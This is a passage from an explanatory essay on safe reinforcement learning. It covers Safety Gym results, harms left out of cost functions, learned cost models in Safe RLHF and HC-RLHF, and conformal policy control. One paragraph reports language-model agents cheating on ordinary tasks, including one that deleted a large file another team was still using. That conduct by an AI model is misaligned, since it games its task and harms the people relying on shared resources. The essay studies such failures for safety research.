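They measured unsafe learning by the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. An agent that averaged exactly 25 per episode would have a cost rate of 0.025. An algorithm can't get a good score by behaving well only at the end of training. But because the cost rate is an average, a training run that swings between 0 and 50 per episode scores the same as one that stays at 25, and in a long run, later low-cost episodes can offset high costs at the start.

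The comparison included two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), along with Lagrangian versions of both and the original CPO. These are the averages at the end of training over all 18 environments, relative to PPO:

| Algorithm | Return | Constraint violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
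| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

Constraint violation is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, divided by how far PPO's cost exceeds it. If PPO ended with a cost of 125 per episode, 100 over the limit of 25, a score of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 84, and a score of 0.018 would mean a cost of about 27.

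### The price of safety

The Lagrangian agents more or less kept to the limit, but they earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because PPO earns part of its reward by driving straight through hazards. It is hard to say how much is avoidable without knowing the best return any policy could get within the limit.

The loss also depends heavily on the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.565 with the point robot but 0.054 with the four-legged walker, where PPO-Lagrangian had 0.0. Ordinary PPO learned to walk easily. The constrained agents kept their costs low, but this isn't much of an achievement, because a robot that makes hardly any progress has few chances to run into things.

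CPO broke the limit while getting its higher return, so it isn't a good compromise. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps to it. With the four-legged walker, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which wasn't trained to respect it.

### What happens to guarantees under approximation

CPO is designed to enforce the limit throughout training, whereas a Lagrangian method has no guarantee of meeting it until it has converged. In Safety Gym, however, the Lagrangian methods kept to the limit much better. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and note that their result contradicts the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Ray's co-author Achiam was the lead author of that paper, so bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is weaker because Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and left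 out a failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments.

A plausible explanation is that a Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty for as long as the measured cost is too high, whatever the reason. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update, so if its estimates are wrong in the same direction every time, the correction never gets stronger. A method whose proof assumes accurate estimates can therefore keep to its limits less well in practice than a crude rule that reacts to mistakes.

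This matters for the Lyapunov method, whose guarantee also depends on accurate estimates. Ray and colleagues cite three papers that Ghavamzadeh co-wrote (the longer CVaR paper and both Lyapunov papers) but ran none of the algorithms in them. They call CPO closely connected to the parameter-adjusting Lyapunov variant. Chow and colleagues show that the Lyapunov condition becomes CPO's constraint if the spare budget is the same in every state and the condition is averaged over states.

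CPO's poor results are therefore a reason to doubt that this variant would do well in Safety Gym, but they do not test it. They are even weaker evidence about the variant that corrects actions, though Ray and colleagues warn that methods of that kind can be sensitive to how the robot's actions are encoded.

The 2019 scores are too old to rank current algorithms. Two benchmarks from 2023, Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD, include a wider range of robots, tasks and algorithms.

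Apart from the scores, Ray and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an agent with neither a model of its environment nor a store of past experience has to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. If it behaves safely for a while, its recent data contain no accidents to learn from. They therefore consider agents with a model or a memory more promising.

Some of the 2019 Lyapunov agents have such a memory, because they store past experience and train on it repeatedly. This may help them avoid repeating accidents. In most of Chow and colleagues' simulated tasks, these agents learned faster than those that used only fresh data, but they controlled their costs less tightly. The likely reason is that the stored data came from older policies, which makes the current policy's cost harder to estimate.

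## Do specified constraints help when the objective is wrong?

An agent can keep to its limit and still do harm, if the cost function leaves that harm out. To put the objection exactly, split the expected harm of a policy $\pi$ into two parts:

$$H(\pi) = C(\pi) + U(\pi).$$

$C$ is the expected total of the specified cost, and $U$ is the expected harm that nobody listed. A CMDP keeps $C(\pi)$ at or below $d$, so total expected harm satisfies $H(\pi) \le d + U(\pi)$. This doesn't limit $H(\pi)$, because $U(\pi)$ can be arbitrarily large.

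None of Ghavamzadeh's three kinds of method accounts for harm that the specified cost or return omits. A CVaR limit controls the worst episodes as measured by the specified cost $C$, so an episode full of unlisted harm may count as one of the best. A Lyapunov function makes the limit on $C$ hold during training, but $C$ still omits the same harm. A high-confidence test bounds the expected return, and if the return ignores some harm, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

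### A vase that costs nothing

In Safety Gym's Goal1 task, a robot has to reach a goal while avoiding danger zones. The scene also contains a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost. (In the harder Goal2, hitting a vase does count.) An algorithm could therefore get a perfect safety score on Goal1 while knocking the vase over in every episode.

A limit can even cause the agent to break the vase. Suppose the straight route to the goal runs through a danger zone, a short detour on the left hits the vase, and a longer detour on the right touches nothing. An agent with no limit goes straight through and leaves the vase intact. An agent with a strict limit on time in danger zones takes the left detour because it is shorter than the right one. It avoids the listed harm but causes an unlisted one, and it has no information about which is worse.

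Today's language-model agents have a similar problem. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes a case much like the vase. An agent told to free up space in a shared cache did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

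These tests don't measure whether a cost constraint would have helped. A cost on deleting files in use would have covered this case if someone had thought to specify it beforehand.

### Replies from Safety Gym's developers

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", because someone still has to specify the costs. They reply that nobody has to write the costs by hand, because the techniques that learn a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost.

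They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s helps. A reward for assembling widgets may be of little use to a robot that has to assemble doodads, but a cost for hitting people applies to both jobs. If so, an agent could learn a prohibition once and keep it across tasks. They argue that building this separation into the problem should also make learning more efficient, because the agent searches a narrower and more useful set of behaviours.

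The conjecture is plausible for a prohibition on hitting people, but their experiments don't test it, because all the costs in Safety Gym are hand-written and the agents learn each task separately. Some prohibitions also depend on the task. For example, cutting human skin is harmful in a widget factory but necessary in an operating theatre. Transfer could save people from teaching the same prohibition again, but they would still have to teach it the first time, because a cost function learned in a factory without vases has no data showing that vases matter.

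Ray and colleagues are more critical of methods that have no separate cost function. They consider it inadequate to define safety only through the return, whether by a risk measure, a minimum value or steady improvement, because this mixes up an agent's task performance with its safety. For example, a very slow robot and one that injures someone might have the same low return.

This criticism applies to the CVaR method in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 paper, which limits the tail of the same cost that it minimises, and to the high-confidence tests, which require a minimum return. It doesn't apply to the longer CVaR paper, which can limit the tail of a separate cost. Ray and colleagues themselves list that formulation among the extensions of the CMDP. The criticism also has little force where the aim is to avoid a low return, as for an investor who fears ruin.

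### Learning the cost from people

The reply about learned costs is easier to test, because researchers have since tried it on language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximize a reward learned from people's preferences between outputs. Ordinary RLHF generally uses one reward for everything, so a model may learn to refuse too much or to help with things it shouldn't.

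Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects two sets of comparisons. In one, people choose the more helpful of two answers, and in the other, the more harmful. The first set trains a reward model and the second trains a cost model, which is a learned cost function. The language model then maximises the average reward while keeping the average learned cost at or below zero and staying fairly close to the model it started from. This is a CMDP in which each episode is a single answer.

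Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. Philip Thomas, Ghavamzadeh's co-author on the 2015 high-confidence papers, is one of the authors, and the structure is much the same as in 2015. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the available prompts into a training set and a test set and then works in two stages:

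- During training, the average cost plus a safety margin has to stay below the limit, which a Lagrangian method enforces. The margin grows with the spread of the costs. It is deliberately larger than the final test requires, because repeated training on the same prompts makes a model look safer on them than it will on new ones.
- The finished model then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. If an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

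The 2015 tests had to reweight old episodes because trying out the new policy might have harmed customers. HC-RLHF doesn't need to, since a language model can answer test prompts without any user seeing the answers.

With a tolerated error probability of $\delta = 0.1$ and a small language model (Qwen2-1.5B), HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 clean trials in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the guarantee well. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting a bad one. In a separate comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Chittepu and colleagues tried five increasingly strict limits, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

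In all these experiments, "unsafe" means that the average learned cost on a large set of new prompts is above the limit. The same cost model defines harm in training, the safety test and the final check. As a rough outside check, GPT-4 compared the answers that Llama models trained with the two methods gave to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. This is some evidence that the learned cost tracks harm as another judge sees it, although luck could just about explain a lead of that size.

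There is also a difficulty with the zero point. The cost model learns from comparisons, through the formula

$$P(\text{answer } a \text{ is more harmful than } b) = \sigma\big(C(a) - C(b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two costs matters. Adding 10 to every cost would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies. Safe RLHF has extra terms in its training that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. Chittepu and colleagues leave those terms out, yet still treat a cost above zero as harmful. It is therefore unclear how much harm their limit of zero allows.

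The limit also applies only to average harm, so harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. The guarantee assumes that users keep sending the same kinds of prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common after release and that users may rephrase them to evade detection.

### What an error in the cost model does to the limit

Suppose the cost model understates the harm of a policy's outputs by $\varepsilon$ on average. If the learned cost meets the limit $d$, then

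$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{true harm}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{learned cost}] + \varepsilon \le d + \varepsilon.$$

If the cost model can underestimate the true cost by 2, a limit of 5 on the learned cost allows a true cost of up to 7. In HC-RLHF, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $d + \varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$, if the test's other assumptions are correct. More test prompts make the estimate of the average learned cost more precise, but they don't reduce $\varepsilon$, the error in the cost model, which now includes the unlisted harm $U$.

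Learning the cost from people can still be a big improvement. People who compare answers may recognise harms they would not have thought to list, and a cost model can extend their judgements to new cases. But $\varepsilon$ has to be small for the deployed policy, and a cost model that is accurate on its training data may be much less accurate on that policy's answers.

Optimisation tends to make the error bigger. Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a true harm of 0.5, and the cost model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The lowest of 100 such errors is typically about −2.5, so the candidate with the lowest learned cost will come out at about −2 and easily pass a limit of zero. The errors average roughly zero over all 100 candidates, but $\varepsilon$ is about 2.5 for the chosen one.

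In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) discuss this effect, known in decision analysis as the optimizer's curse, and add that it compounds over successive rounds. Hard optimisation moves a policy away from the data on which the estimates were reliable. The errors are larger there, so the next round has more error to exploit. With a learned cost, the danger is probably greatest for answers that are both helpful and harmful, because their helpfulness raises the reward and they get past the limit most easily when the cost model underestimates their harm.

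A held-out test can catch a model that did well on its training prompts by chance, but not one that benefits from a mistake in the cost model, because the same cost model scores the test. People could score the held-out answers instead. The bound would then cover whatever harm those people can recognise, but every candidate would need new human judgements.

### Staying close to a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues credit *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the 2015 paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, as a foundation for later methods that guarantee constraints with high probability. Those methods can only accept or reject a finished policy, while conformal policy control can also make one more conservative.

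The method starts with a policy already known to be safe and an optimised policy that may not be. It caps how much more likely the optimised policy may be than the safe one to take any given action. The cap starts low and rises in steps. At each step, the method estimates the capped policy's risk by reweighting data from earlier policies (at first only the safe one), then adds an allowance for the next, unseen case. It stops raising the cap before this total exceeds the user's tolerance.

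The method guarantees that the expected loss stays within the tolerance, plus a term that is small if no single data point has much influence on the cap. This guarantee holds on average over situations, so it doesn't show that a particular action is safe. It also assumes that the kinds of situation don't change, and its proof requires exact weights, which the method only approximates in practice. In simulated biomolecular design, over 80% of an uncontrolled model's proposals became infeasible, while the controlled versions kept the rate down. With a fairly loose tolerance, the controlled versions also found slightly better designs, probably because they wasted fewer attempts.

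The loss in that experiment is correct by construction, because every sequence is either feasible or infeasible. If a loss omits a harm, the guarantee doesn't cover that harm. But staying close to a safe policy gives some protection that a cost limit lacks. If the new policy is never more than three times as likely as the safe one to take any action, then any harm from a single decision is at most three times as great on average, even if nobody has listed that harm. A robot that hits a vase in 1% of decisions under the safe policy would do so in at most 3% under the new one.

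This protection weakens quickly, though. Over 20 decisions, the factor could grow to $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. The method also chooses the cap based on the listed loss, so it will allow a high cap if that loss stays low, regardless of what happens to the vases.

### CVaR over possible reward functions

CVaR can address uncertainty about the objective, but only if it is calculated over possible reward functions. In Chow and Ghavamzadeh's papers, the cost function is fixed and the outcomes vary from episode to episode. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) treats the reward function as uncertain. Its agent uses human demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over the reward functions that could explain them. It then chooses a policy based on a weighted mix of the policy's average return and CVaR over that distribution.

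Suppose the demonstrators never hit a vase. They may have cared about vases, or there may have been none in their way. The agent gives a 90% probability to reward functions in which vases don't matter and 10% to ones in which breaking a vase reduces the reward by 10. A short route that breaks a vase is worth 10 if vases don't matter and 0 if they do, while a longer route that avoids the vase is worth 8 either way. The short route has the higher average, 9 compared with 8. But in the worst 10% of cases it is worth 0, so an agent that gives enough weight to CVaR takes the longer route.

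Here the agent avoids a harm that nobody has told it to avoid, which no limit on a fixed cost can achieve. This works only because the distribution includes a reward function in which vases matter. If every candidate reward is a weighted sum of speed and battery use, the short route scores better under all of them, and the agent will choose it however cautious it is. The agent may also choose the short route if the reward function in which vases matter has a very small probability. If that probability is 0.1% instead of 10%, the worst 10% of cases for the short route average 9.9, and the agent breaks the vase.

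### Ghavamzadeh's work on learned rewards

On his homepage, as of 2025, Ghavamzadeh states no view on AI alignment, but he describes work on learned objectives. He was science tech lead of RLHF for Amazon's Nova models, released in December 2024. He also reports that Apple used Mirror Descent Policy Optimization, which he co-developed, as the main RLHF algorithm for its Apple Intelligence language models. Such an algorithm trains a model on a given reward but does not determine whether that reward is right. Neither fact is evidence that Amazon or Apple used a separate cost constraint.

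The two 2025 papers on the homepage return to older themes. One is about quantile criteria, which include VaR, and the other is about conservative bandits, which learn while keeping their performance close to a baseline.

His paper most relevant to $\varepsilon$ is *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), which studies image generators trained against a model that scores how well a picture fits its prompt. If the training goes too far, the scores keep rising while people find that the pictures fit less well. The paper proposes comparing a picture's score for its own prompt with its scores for contrasting prompts, such as "a blue cube on a red sphere" in place of "a red cube on a blue sphere". If the scores are nearly the same, the reward model barely distinguishes the prompts, and the method lowers the picture's reward. This reduces the reward for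 errors the reward model makes with low confidence, but a picture still gets the full reward when the model is confidently wrong.
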